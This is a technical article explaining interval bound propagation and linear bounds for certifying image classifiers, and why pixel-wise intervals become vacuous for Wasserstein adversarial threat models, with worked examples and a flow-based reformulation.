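# Limits of interval bound propagation when the threat model is not a norm ball

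## How interval bounds certify a network, and where the input box comes in

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network gives the same answer to every input in some neighbourhood of a given one. It starts from a lower and an upper limit for each number in the input, uses these to derive limits for each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the limits at the output leave only one class that can win, the proof is complete. Researchers have used IBP mainly on image classifiers, and mainly against an attacker who may change every pixel by a small fixed amount. A lower and an upper limit per pixel describe that attacker's possible inputs exactly, but for most other attackers they describe a larger set than the attacker can reach. The method's usefulness then depends largely on how much larger that set is.

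### Attacks, threat sets and certificates

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes the network misclassify it. The threat set of an input contains every input that an attacker may substitute for it. A network is robust at an input if it correctly classifies every member of that input's threat set.

Most of the literature takes the threat set to be a ball in one of three norms. The l∞ ball of radius ε contains every input in which no coordinate has moved by more than ε. The l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the l1 ball limits the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. With two coordinates, these sets are a square, a disc and a diamond. Image researchers usually quote l∞ radii in steps of pixel brightness, which is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up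 to eight steps.

One way to test a network is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that increase the network's error, and moves the result back into the threat set whenever it strays outside. A network that withstands PGD may still be fragile, because the attack may miss the bad input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with an image of a handwritten eight, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They ran PGD for 200 steps with ten random restarts, and the network still classified the image as an "eight" under the worst change of size 0.1 that PGD found. An exhaustive search of the same threat set found a change that made the network classify it as a "two".

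A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer on every input in a threat set, so no later attack that stays inside the set can overturn it. Certificates are much harder to obtain than good results against attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an l∞ radius of 2/255, the network withstood AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, on 72.41% of the evaluation images, but a leading verifier could certify none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten images are a small sample, and failing to certify an image does not show that an attack on it exists. The network may well be robust on most of them, but nobody can prove it with a practical amount of computation.

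As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, proving even simple properties of a neural network is an NP-complete problem, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore often compute a conservative bound, a set that contains every output the attacker can produce and probably some that the attacker cannot, and check the whole set. This never certifies a fragile input, but it may fail to certify a robust one, and it fails more often when the bound is looser. Researchers report the outcome as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for a stated threat set.

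### Carrying intervals through the layers

IBP is the simplest bound of this kind. Suppose that the inputs to some layer lie in a box, with one interval per coordinate, and write the box as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r. The layer first computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Gowal and colleagues give the rule for this step:

- the new centre is Wc + b;
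- the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive.

The second line computes the worst case. Input j can change unit i by at most |W_ij| times r_j in either direction, and the rule adds these changes as if they all had the same sign. This can happen over a box, so the interval for a single unit is exact.

The interval then passes through a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The value before the ReLU is called the unit's pre-activation. Because the ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new interval. These two steps repeat layer after layer until they produce intervals for the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to the classes. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. It is at least the lower limit for the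 correct class minus the upper limit for the rival. If this difference is positive for every rival, the input is certified.

A network with two hidden units shows where IBP loses precision. The units are ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), the output is the first minus the second, and the input is (1, 0.5), with each coordinate allowed to vary by ±0.1. The pre-activations have centres 1.5 and 0.5, each with radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so their intervals are [1.3, 1.7] and [0.3, 0.7]. Both intervals lie above zero, so the ReLU doesn't change them. IBP computes the output's lower bound from the smallest first unit and the largest second unit, 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and its upper bound from the reverse, 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

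The true range is [0.8, 1.2]. As long as both units are positive, the output equals (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and x2 runs from 0.4 to 0.6. An output of 0.6 would require the first unit to be 1.3, which needs x1 = 0.9, and the second to be 0.7, which needs x1 = 1.1, but x1 can't have both values at once. IBP doesn't rule out this combination because, after the first layer, it keeps a separate interval for each unit and doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs. If the classification stayed the same only for outputs above 0.7, the input would be robust, but IBP would fail to certify it.

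Part of this loss is avoidable. Suppose the network had two logits, A equal to twice the first hidden unit and B equal to the sum of both hidden units, so the margin A − B is again the first unit minus the second. Separate intervals of [2.6, 3.4] for A and [1.6, 2.4] for B guarantee a margin of only 0.2. Gowal and colleagues instead subtract the weights of the two logits first and compute one interval for the difference, which brings the guaranteed margin back to 0.6. This is still below the true 0.8 because the earlier layer has already lost the connection between the units.

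Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also attributes this looseness to interval arithmetic ignoring the dependencies between a layer's inputs, and adds that each layer further inflates the already inflated intervals it receives from the one before. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that, for a general function, finding the smallest intervals that contain all its values is an intractable optimisation problem. Bound propagation instead computes valid intervals that are larger than necessary.

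### Why researchers use so loose a bound

Computing the intervals in IBP takes about as much computation as running the network forward twice, and researchers can train a network to suit IBP. Gowal and colleagues timed one training pass through MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds, and training on PGD examples took 8.5 seconds. A rival provable method, which derives its bounds from linear programming, took two minutes.

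Speed matters because the bound must be computed at every training step. Certified training means training a network on a provable upper bound of its worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses a lower bound instead, because the attack may not find the worst input. IBP training computes a loss on hypothetical scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Gowal and colleagues mix this loss with the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. They start with only the ordinary loss and a radius of zero, then introduce the IBP loss and slowly increase the radius. They found in ablation tests that the gradual increase was necessary.

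Networks trained with IBP adapt to the bound. The paper compares the error rate that IBP could guarantee on these networks with the rate that a solver needing far more computation could guarantee. The rates were 8.21% and 8.05% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and 68.44% and 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 55.88% against 49.98%. So the looseness in the two-unit example comes from that network's weights as much as from the method, and training can push the weights towards values at which the bounds lose little precision. On a network trained without regard to IBP, the bounds are usually far too loose to prove anything.

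The results set records at the time, lowering the guaranteed error on MNIST at radius 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its guaranteed error at 1/255 was 93.87%. The network is a poor classifier, misclassifying 84.04% of the images even with no attacker, but the guarantee is not vacuous (true but excluding nothing), because it is below the 99.9% error of a network that always gives the same answer.

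Training with tighter bounds has so far mostly produced worse networks than training with IBP. Melis and colleagues report consistently worse results with tighter relaxations, and they cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. The best current methods keep the interval bound and mix it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the mixture that Melis and colleagues propose reaches a certified accuracy of 65.08%, against 55.99% for IBP alone. At 8/255 the mixture barely improves on IBP, with 35.84% against 35.28%, and a specialised architecture without ReLUs does better, at 40.39%.

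Kaulen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They tuned old and new methods with equal care and compared them across the full trade-off between accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy. At the smaller radii, the newer methods still had a real advantage. At 8/255, progress had stalled, and plain IBP was still among the best methods when clean accuracy is the priority. They also found that researchers commonly tune settings on the test images, which inflates the published figures. All these numbers are for l∞ balls, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to more complex threat models.

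### Linear bounds and the support function

Linear bound propagation, the main alternative to IBP, keeps information that IBP discards. It bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of the input, then maximises the upper bound and minimises the lower bound over the threat set. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a well-known version of this method.

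CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden units. Each of these units is the ReLU of a pre-activation. CROWN replaces the ReLU with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. The valid lines depend on the interval [l, u] that contains the pre-activation. If l is positive, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and if u is negative, the unit is always zero. The line is exact in both cases. If the interval straddles zero, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The pre-activation is itself a linear function of the previous layer, so substituting that function carries the bound back one layer, and CROWN repeats this until it reaches the input.

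In the two-unit example, both pre-activations are positive throughout the box, so both lines are exact and the substitution gives (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2). The x1 terms cancel, leaving 2·x2, whose range over the box is [0.8, 1.2], the true output range. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that linear bound propagation makes no error on a composition of linear functions. Its errors come from ReLUs whose input intervals straddle zero, and the errors grow with the width of those intervals. The method therefore still needs an interval for every pre-activation before it can draw its lines. Some versions take these intervals from IBP to save time, and then a loose interval in an early layer loosens the linear bounds too.

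It also takes more computation and memory. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core to certify an input for a network of more than 10,000 units, which was fast for a verifier in 2018 but is slow for a step that training would have to repeat millions of times. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a standard implementation of CROWN needed substantially more memory than IBP. IBP is therefore used mainly in training. To check the finished network, the leading verifiers combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, *Closing the Loop*, 2026).

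For threat sets other than the l∞ ball, the last step of linear bound propagation matters most. Once the bound is a linear function a·x of the input, plus a constant, the verifier has to find its largest value on the threat set. For a norm ball of radius ε around x0, Zhang and colleagues give the answer in closed form. It is a·x0 plus ε times a norm of a, and the norm depends on the ball:

- for the l∞ ball, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a;
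- for the l2 ball, the Euclidean length of a;
- for the l1 ball, the largest absolute value among the entries of a.

The support function of a set is the largest value that a linear function a·x takes on the set, considered as a function of the coefficients a. To find the smallest value, we maximise −a·x and change the sign. The definition doesn't require the set to be a ball, or require a norm at all. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) sets up linear bounds for an arbitrary set of inputs. It shows that the last step, finding the extreme values of those bounds over the set, can work for a discrete set in which the attacker replaces words with synonyms.

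### Two places for the intervals

IBP can only start from a box. When the threat set has another shape, the obvious approach is to start from its bounding box, the smallest product of intervals, one per coordinate, that contains the set. In terms of the support function, the bounding box records how far the set extends along each coordinate axis and discards the function's values in all other directions. The l∞, l2 and l1 balls of radius 0.1 around the same point have the same bounding box, although in two dimensions the l1 ball fills only half of it. IBP therefore computes the same bounds for all three when it starts from that box.

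Another option is to skip the input box and start the intervals at the first layer's pre-activations. These are linear functions of the input, so the support function of the threat set gives the exact range of each one over that set. Ordinary IBP then carries these ranges through the rest of the network. This option is easy to overlook because it gives the same bounds as the input box when the threat set is an l∞ ball.

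In the two-unit network, the first pre-activation is x1 + x2. It can change by up to 0.2 in either direction over the bounding box, but by only 0.1 over the l1 ball of radius 0.1, because the attacker has to divide one perturbation budget between the two coordinates. The table follows both cases through to the output.

| Threat set (radius 0.1) | Range of x1 + x2, from the bounding box | Range of x1 + x2, from the support function | Output, intervals start at the input | Output, intervals start at the first layer | True range of the output |
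|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ ball | [1.3, 1.7] | [1.3, 1.7] | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| l2 ball | [1.3, 1.7] | about [1.36, 1.64] | [0.6, 1.4] | about [0.72, 1.28] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| l1 ball | [1.3, 1.7] | [1.4, 1.6] | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |

The l1 row ends with the exact answer only because the example is so small. But intervals from the support function are never wider than intervals from the bounding box, because the threat set lies inside the box. They can be far narrower when a unit depends on many coordinates. For example, a unit that sums all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can change by up to 784ε over the bounding box of an l1 ball of radius ε, but only by up to ε over the ball itself.

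Starting the intervals at the first layer's pre-activations does not fix the problem seen in the two-unit network. After the first layer, IBP still treats the units as if each could reach its limit independently of the others, and for the l∞ ball the output interval stays at [0.6, 1.4]. Starting later also requires maximising a linear function over the threat set twice for every first-layer unit, once for each limit. For a norm ball, a formula gives the maximum. Other threat sets may need a sorting procedure, a linear program or a search, and for some the maximum may be infeasible to compute. Anyone who claims that intervals cannot handle a certain attack, such as one that moves pixel mass about (an optimal-transport attack), therefore has to specify where the intervals start, because the claim may hold for intervals on the pixels but not for intervals on the first layer's pre-activations.

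## Moving pixel mass: why intervals on pixels exclude almost nothing

An optimal-transport attack changes an image by moving brightness from some pixels to others. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced it as a threat model for image classifiers and claimed that interval bounds are "inherently at odds" with such attacks. Whether the claim holds depends on how much the attacker can change a single pixel, which depends on the size of the threat set. For CIFAR-10 alone, researchers have used sizes that differ by a factor of about 500.

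### Transport cost and the Wasserstein ball

The threat model treats brightness as mass lying on the pixel grid. Let x and x' be two greyscale images with n pixels each, both divided by their own total brightness so that their entries sum to 1. A transport plan is an n-by-n table Π of non-negative numbers, in which Π_ij is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. Row i must sum to x_i, because all the mass at pixel i either moves or stays where it is, and column j must sum to x'_j. A cost matrix C lists the distance C_ij between pixels i and j. Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance, measured in pixels.

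The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(x, x') = the minimum of Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij over all transport plans Π from x to x'.

The objective and the constraints are both linear in Π, so this is a linear programme. For an MNIST image, it has 784² = 614,656 unknowns.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x contains every image within Wasserstein distance ε of x. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 1% by ten pixels. In colour images, mass moves only within its own colour channel, so an attacker can't turn red into blue.

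Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference between transport distance and the l∞ norm with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change in transport distance, because the mass moves only one pixel, but it is the largest possible change in the l∞ norm. Making every pixel greyer is a small change in the l∞ norm but a large one in transport distance, because mass has to move halfway across the image.

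A row of three white pixels followed by three black ones shows the same contrast. Shifting the pattern by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, because all the mass moves one pixel, and it changes two pixels by the full range. Fading the row to a uniform mid-grey gives a distance of 1.5, because half the mass moves three pixels, but it changes no pixel by more than 0.5. For a row of 300 white pixels followed by 300 black ones, the distance is still 1 for the shift but 150 for the fade.

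A one-pixel shift still moves an image ten times as far in Wasserstein distance as a radius of 0.1 allows, so a ball of that radius does not contain the shift that motivates it. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured the average distance produced by ordinary changes to MNIST images in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. It was 1.0 for a shift by 5% of the image's width, 0.5 for a rotation by five degrees, and 0.3 for a mild blur.

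### Fixing the total brightness

The original definition is flawed because it divides each image by its own total brightness, and so ignores any change in that total. Hu and colleagues took the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist the attack, and divided every test image by 30. The dimmed images are at distance zero from the originals under this definition, but the network misclassified 86% of them.

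Hu and colleagues therefore define a constrained Wasserstein ball. An image x' belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

- its Wasserstein distance from x is at most ε;
- its total brightness equals that of x;
- every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

They note that the original attack already rescaled its images to the old total, so it did not exploit the error in the definition. The error still matters for interval bounds, because under the original definition an attacker can dim any image almost to black even at radius zero, so the interval for every pixel reaches down to nearly zero.

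Wong and colleagues enforced the limit on pixel values by clipping. Their code first brought the image into the Wasserstein ball and then lowered any value above 1 to 1. Clipping destroys mass, so the clipped image may lie outside the ball. This rarely happened with the original attack, because it often used less than half of its budget. When Hu and colleagues combined a stronger attack with the same clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average.

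Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, ran an attack on 100 MNIST images without limiting pixel values. The brightest pixel reached 4.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and in the worst image almost 16% of the mass lay above that maximum.

Papers also follow two conventions for colour. Hu and colleagues normalise each of the three channels separately and add the three distances. Wu and colleagues set the budget as a share of the whole image's mass. If the channels are about equally bright, the same radius therefore allows about three times as much movement within a single channel under the second convention.

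### Why attacks did not settle the matter

Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3% at a radius of 0.1. They then trained a network on such adversarial images. Its accuracy was 80.69% on unaltered images and 76% under the attack, so the defence appeared to remove nearly all of the attack's effect.

Hu and colleagues attacked the same defence again at about the same radius and reduced the network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 82% under the old attack. The old attack took small steps and used only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, meaning whether brightening the pixel would increase or decrease the network's error. Larger steps alone reduced the accuracy to 55%, and using the size of the gradient as well accounted for the rest of the drop. On MNIST, at a radius of about 0.13, the same two changes reduced the accuracy from 94% to 88% and then to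 39%.

The old attack scored 76% in the original paper and 82% in the rerun, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The networks were probably not identical, since Wu and colleagues measured 81.68% accuracy on unaltered images for the network that Wong and colleagues released, a point higher than the original paper reported. That one-point difference can't account for a gap of six points, so the attacks were probably set up differently as well. The original attack enlarged the ball in stages until the network failed, and its strength depends heavily on its settings.

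The radii may not match exactly either. Hu and colleagues report the radius multiplied by the number of pixels, so their value of 100 corresponds to a radius of 0.098 if they count 1,024 pixels per image, or 0.033 if they count all 3,072 channel values. Either way, 82% is roughly the released network's accuracy with no attacker, so the old attack barely lowered accuracy in the rerun. These doubts don't affect the fall from 82% to 20%, because it compares two attacks on the same network at the same radius.

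Wu and colleagues found another weakness in the old attack. For a Wasserstein ball, the PGD step that moves an image back to the nearest point of the threat set is itself an optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues solved it approximately by adding an entropy term, which favours spreading mass evenly and makes the problem much faster to solve.

Wu and colleagues tested this approximation on two random 400-pixel images that were 0.797 apart, by projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would have been at a distance of 0.5, but the approximate method returned images at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. In an attack on MNIST with a permitted radius of 0.5, its images were on average only 0.11 away from the originals.

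With an exact projection, Wu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. The old attack, even after they tuned it, only reduced accuracy to 65.6%. At a radius of 0.1, the defended MNIST network's accuracy was 95.0% under the old attack and 1.1% under the new one. An undefended MNIST network kept 63.4% accuracy under the new attack, so adversarial training had apparently fitted the defended network to one weak attack and left it more exposed to others.

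Training against the stronger attack helped. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, the best network that Wu and colleagues trained kept 56.8% accuracy under every attack they tried, against 41.2% for the older defended network. But the older network's scores had also looked good until someone wrote a better attack, and the same could happen to the new one. This is the usual reason to want a certificate, and it is especially strong for the Wasserstein ball, where even keeping an attack inside the threat set is hard to do well.

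### What a certificate would need

Wong and colleagues considered whether existing proof methods could cover their threat model. They looked mainly at duality-based certificates, which bound the network's output by a linear function of the input, much as CROWN does. Applying such a certificate to a new threat set requires computing the set's support function, the largest value of a linear function a·x' over the set. For the Wasserstein ball this is again a linear programme, and they derive a simpler algorithm for it than the one in their attack.

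Wu and colleagues need the same maximum for one of their attacks, and they reduce it to a search over a single number. Written as a maximisation, their result is:

max of a·x' over the ball = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + Σ_i x_i · max_j (a_j − λC_ij) ].

The number λ is the penalty for moving one unit of mass by one pixel. For a given λ, the mass at each pixel i goes to the pixel j with the largest value of a_j minus λ times the distance from i to j. The mass stays at i if no other pixel gives a value larger than a_i. The term λε accounts for the budget. Raising λ makes fewer moves worthwhile but increases the budget term, so the best λ lies between the extremes.

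Any value of the Lagrange multiplier gives a valid upper bound, so a verifier could stop the search early and the proof would still be sound. The formula leaves out the limit on pixel values, so it may overestimate the maximum over the corrected ball. Overestimating is safe in a proof, and the problem remains a linear programme if the limit is added.

The linear part of the certificate is therefore not very difficult, but the ReLUs also require pre-activation intervals, and useful ones are hard to obtain. Wong and colleagues observe that these certificates, like many others, depend on propagating intervals forward from the input. They argue that this fails at the first step, because a perturbation that is small in Wasserstein distance can move all the mass at one pixel to its neighbours, or the neighbours' mass onto that pixel. Each pixel on its own can therefore reach its lowest or highest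 value. Converting the ball into a separate interval for each pixel makes every interval run from 0 to 1, so the bounds are vacuous. They conclude that a guarantee against Wasserstein attacks requires significant progress on this obstacle.

The argument is short, and Wong and colleagues don't say at which radius the intervals become vacuous. That takes a little arithmetic.

### How far one pixel can move

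Suppose pixel values are ordinary brightnesses from 0 to 1, and let S be their total. A radius of ε then gives the attacker a budget of B = εS, where one unit moves one full pixel's brightness by one pixel. The range of a pixel's values over the corrected ball follows from how much of this budget it takes to empty the pixel and to fill it.

To darken a pixel, the attacker has to move its brightness to another pixel, and the nearest neighbour is at distance 1. A pixel of brightness v can therefore fall to v − B, or to 0 if B is at least v. In terms of normalised mass, the pixel can reach 0 once the radius is at least its mass times the distance to a neighbour. This requires the neighbours to have room for the extra brightness. In the middle of a thick white stroke they have none, so the attacker has to use more of the budget to move the brightness to the nearest pixels with room.

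To brighten a pixel, the attacker moves brightness from other pixels, starting with the nearest source. Moving one unit a distance d uses d of the budget B, so if the nearest source is at distance d and has enough brightness, the pixel can rise by B/d, up to a maximum value of 1. If that source runs out, the attacker continues with the next nearest until the budget is spent. The support function gives the same answer when the coefficient a is 1 for the chosen pixel and 0 for all others, provided that the result stays below 1. The optimal multiplier on the budget is then 1/d, where d is the distance to the farthest source used.

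The word "vacuous" makes sense here only because pixel values are limited to 1. Without that limit, a pixel's maximum value would be the total brightness of the image, and gathering all of a digit's brightness in one pixel would require a far larger perturbation than any radius in these experiments allows.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with an average brightness of about 0.13, so a typical digit has a total brightness of about 100, and a pixel at full brightness holds about 0.01 of the mass. At a radius of 0.1 the budget is 10, and at 0.01 it is 1. The smaller radius is close to what anyone has certified. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the first certified defence against this attack, using random noise instead of intervals. It guarantees the correct answer for half of the MNIST test images up to a radius of 0.0132, and up to 0.000223 on CIFAR-10.

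The table gives the range for each of five kinds of pixel in a digit with a total brightness of 100. "Distance" is measured from a black pixel to the nearest fully white pixel, and from a white pixel to the nearest black one.

| Pixel | Distance | Range at radius 0.1 | Range at radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, at the edge of a stroke | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| White, inside a stroke | 2 | [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
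| Black, beside a stroke | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Black, in the background | 5 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.2] |
| Black, in a far corner | 13 | [0, 0.77] | [0, 0.08] |

At a radius of 0.1, the interval is [0, 1] for every pixel within ten pixels of a stroke. This covers almost the whole image for a digit of ordinary width, so Wong and colleagues are literally right about this radius. Only pixels in some corners keep an upper limit below 1, which doesn't help because digits sit in the middle of the frame. The box around an image of a three then contains ordinary images of eights and fives. A verifier that starts from this box would have to show that the network classifies all of them as threes, which is false for any accurate network, so certified training can't help either.

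The figures depend on the digit. A thin "one" with a total brightness of 50 gives the attacker half the budget, and background pixels more than five pixels from the stroke have an upper limit below 1. To save computation, Wong and colleagues let their attack move mass only within a five-by-five neighbourhood, so black pixels more than two rows or columns from any non-black pixel stay black. A certificate for the full ball can't rely on this restriction, because another attacker may move a little mass a long way.

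At a radius of 0.01, most of the intervals exclude something. A background pixel five pixels from the nearest stroke can't rise above 0.2, and the middle of a thick stroke stays at least half bright. Only the intervals for pixels at the edges of the strokes and just beside them are vacuous, but these are the pixels that identify the digit. If a digit has a total brightness of 100 and its strokes are nowhere more than two pixels wide, every white pixel lies at an edge and can fall to 0, so the box contains an all-black image. Two such digits from different classes, say a zero and an eight, both have this image in their boxes. No classifier can assign it both labels, so at most one of the two digits can receive a certificate, whatever the network.

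The ball contains nothing like the black image. At this radius, moving the brightness of one full pixel by one pixel uses the attacker's whole budget. Levine and Feizi show more generally that, since mass that moves at all moves by at least one pixel, a Wasserstein distance of ε can change the normalised image by at most 2ε in the l1 norm. For the MNIST digit at 0.01, the pixels that get brighter gain at most 1 unit in total, and the others lose the same amount. The box bounds each pixel as if the full budget were used on that pixel alone. About 600 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit are black. Even if all of them lay ten pixels from the nearest stroke, and most are closer, the box would allow them to gain 60 units in total.

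### The range of a CIFAR-10 pixel

Photographs have no large black background, so a pixel nearly always has neighbours that can both lose and gain brightness. The distance d is then 1, and only the budget matters. A colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with an average brightness a little under 0.5, so its total brightness is about 480, and the total over all three channels is about 1,440.

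At a radius of 0.0002, the convention of Hu and colleagues gives a budget of 0.0002 × 480, or about 0.1. The attacker may use all of it on one channel, so a value of 0.5 can become anything between 0.4 and 0.6. The convention of Wu and colleagues gives a budget of 0.0002 × 1,440, or about 0.3, so the same value can become anything between 0.2 and 0.8. Both intervals exclude some possible values. On the 255-step scale of stored brightness, they allow a change of about 25 and about 74 steps in either direction, respectively.

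These are in effect l∞ radii, because the box around the Wasserstein ball is close to an l∞ ball when every pixel has the same room to move, and they are very large. Even at a radius of 8 steps, the best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is only about 40%. Starting IBP from the box would require certifying a network at a radius between three and nine times as large, to cover a threat set in which the attacker can shift a total of 0.1 or 0.3 of one pixel's brightness to a neighbour. The box allows a change of that size in all 3,072 channel values at once.

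Once the budget reaches about 1, the intervals are vacuous for every pixel, including fully black and fully white ones. For a mid-grey pixel, half that budget is enough. A budget of 1 corresponds to a radius of 1/480, or about 0.002, if each channel is normalised separately, and to about 0.0007 if the whole image is normalised together. Wong and colleagues tested their defence at a radius of 0.1, which is roughly 50 times or more the radius at which a box stops excluding anything. Wu and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 attacks at radii from 0.001 to 0.005, which are also above the threshold for their convention.

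The strongest attacks do change some pixels by large amounts, as the box allows, but only a few in each image. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations traced the outlines of objects. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, which favours spreading each pixel's mass over its surroundings. With an exact projection, the outlines disappeared and the attack mainly moved the mass of a few pixels. The wide interval for a single pixel is therefore realistic, because an attacker can reach its ends. But an attacker can't push all the pixels that far at once, and a list of separate pixel intervals can't represent this limit.

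Wong and colleagues' objection is therefore correct for intervals on pixels, literally at the radii they used and in practice at much smaller ones. It doesn't apply to intervals that start at the first layer, which the linear maximisation they describe could provide. For example, the value of a unit that sums all the pixels can't change over the corrected ball, because the total brightness is fixed. Over the bounding box of the MNIST digit at radius 0.01, it can rise by 60 or more.

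## Rewriting transport as flows between neighbouring pixels

Interval bound propagation needs the largest and smallest value of every first-layer unit over the Wasserstein ball. Both are easy to find if an attack is described by the mass that crosses each border between adjacent pixels. The size of the attack is then an l1 norm, and a linear function has a simple maximum and minimum over an l1 ball. Levine and Feizi introduced this description to add random noise to it, and other researchers later used it to verify ordinary networks.

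### Flows and their cost

A flow lists the net mass moved between each pair of pixels that share a side. An entry is positive if mass moves right or down, and negative if it moves left or up. An MNIST image has 28 × 27 horizontal pairs and as many vertical pairs, so a flow has 1,512 entries, compared with 614,656 for a transport plan.

Suppose that moving mass costs its city-block distance, which is the number of columns it crosses plus the number of rows. A move of three columns and two rows then costs 5 per unit of mass, exactly as much as five single steps between neighbours, so splitting every long move into single steps doesn't change the cost. Building on a 2007 result by Ling and Okada, Levine and Feizi show that

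W(x, x') = the minimum of Σ_b |δ_b| over all flows δ that turn x into x',

where b runs over the borders. In words, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest l1 norm of any flow that leads from one image to the other.

In a single row of pixels, only one flow leads from x to x'. The amount crossing a border is the mass to its left before the change minus the mass to its left afterwards. If four pixels hold 0.25 each and the attacker turns them into (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.5), the flow is (0, 0, 0.25) and the distance is 0.25. In two dimensions, mass can also circulate around a square of four pixels without changing the image, so many flows lead to the same image. The distance is the smallest total amount that any of these flows moves across borders.

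The attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used straight-line distance instead. City-block distance is at most √2 times straight-line distance, so a certificate for a city-block radius of ε covers a straight-line radius of ε/√2. Levine and Feizi therefore divide their published radii by √2.

### Folding the flow into the first layer

Applying a flow δ to an image x gives x' = x + Aδ, which is linear in the flow. The matrix A has a row for each pixel and a column for each border. Each column contains −1 for the pixel that loses mass, +1 for the neighbour that gains it, and zeros elsewhere. For the row of four pixels, the columns are (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Every column sums to zero, so no flow can change the total mass.

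The first layer of a network is usually linear too, and two linear steps in a row make one. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, use this to build a network that takes flows as its input. They fix a reference image R and represent every other image as R + Aδ. If the first layer computes W1x + b1, it now computes

W1(R + Aδ) + b1 = (W1A)δ + (W1R + b1).

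This is an ordinary first layer with weights W1A and constants W1R + b1, and the rest of the network stays the same. The construction also works for a convolutional network, because a convolution is linear.

The entry of W1A for a given unit and border is the unit's weight on the pixel that gains mass minus its weight on the pixel that loses it. If a unit has weight 2 on one pixel and 3 on the next, moving 0.1 of mass from the first to the second raises the unit's value by 0.1. The unit's sensitivity to the attack therefore depends on how much its weights differ between neighbouring pixels, and adding the same constant to all the weights would not change it.

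### Certifying a ball of flows

The main theorem of Wegel and colleagues turns a certificate for flows into one for images. For any flow δ_x from R to the image x, if the rewritten network gives the same answer for every flow within l1 distance ε of δ_x, then the original network gives the same answer for every image within Wasserstein distance ε of x.

For any image x' in the Wasserstein ball, some flow of l1 norm at most ε takes x to x'. Adding that flow to δ_x gives a flow from R to x' that lies inside the certified l1 ball, so the network assigns x' the same class as x.

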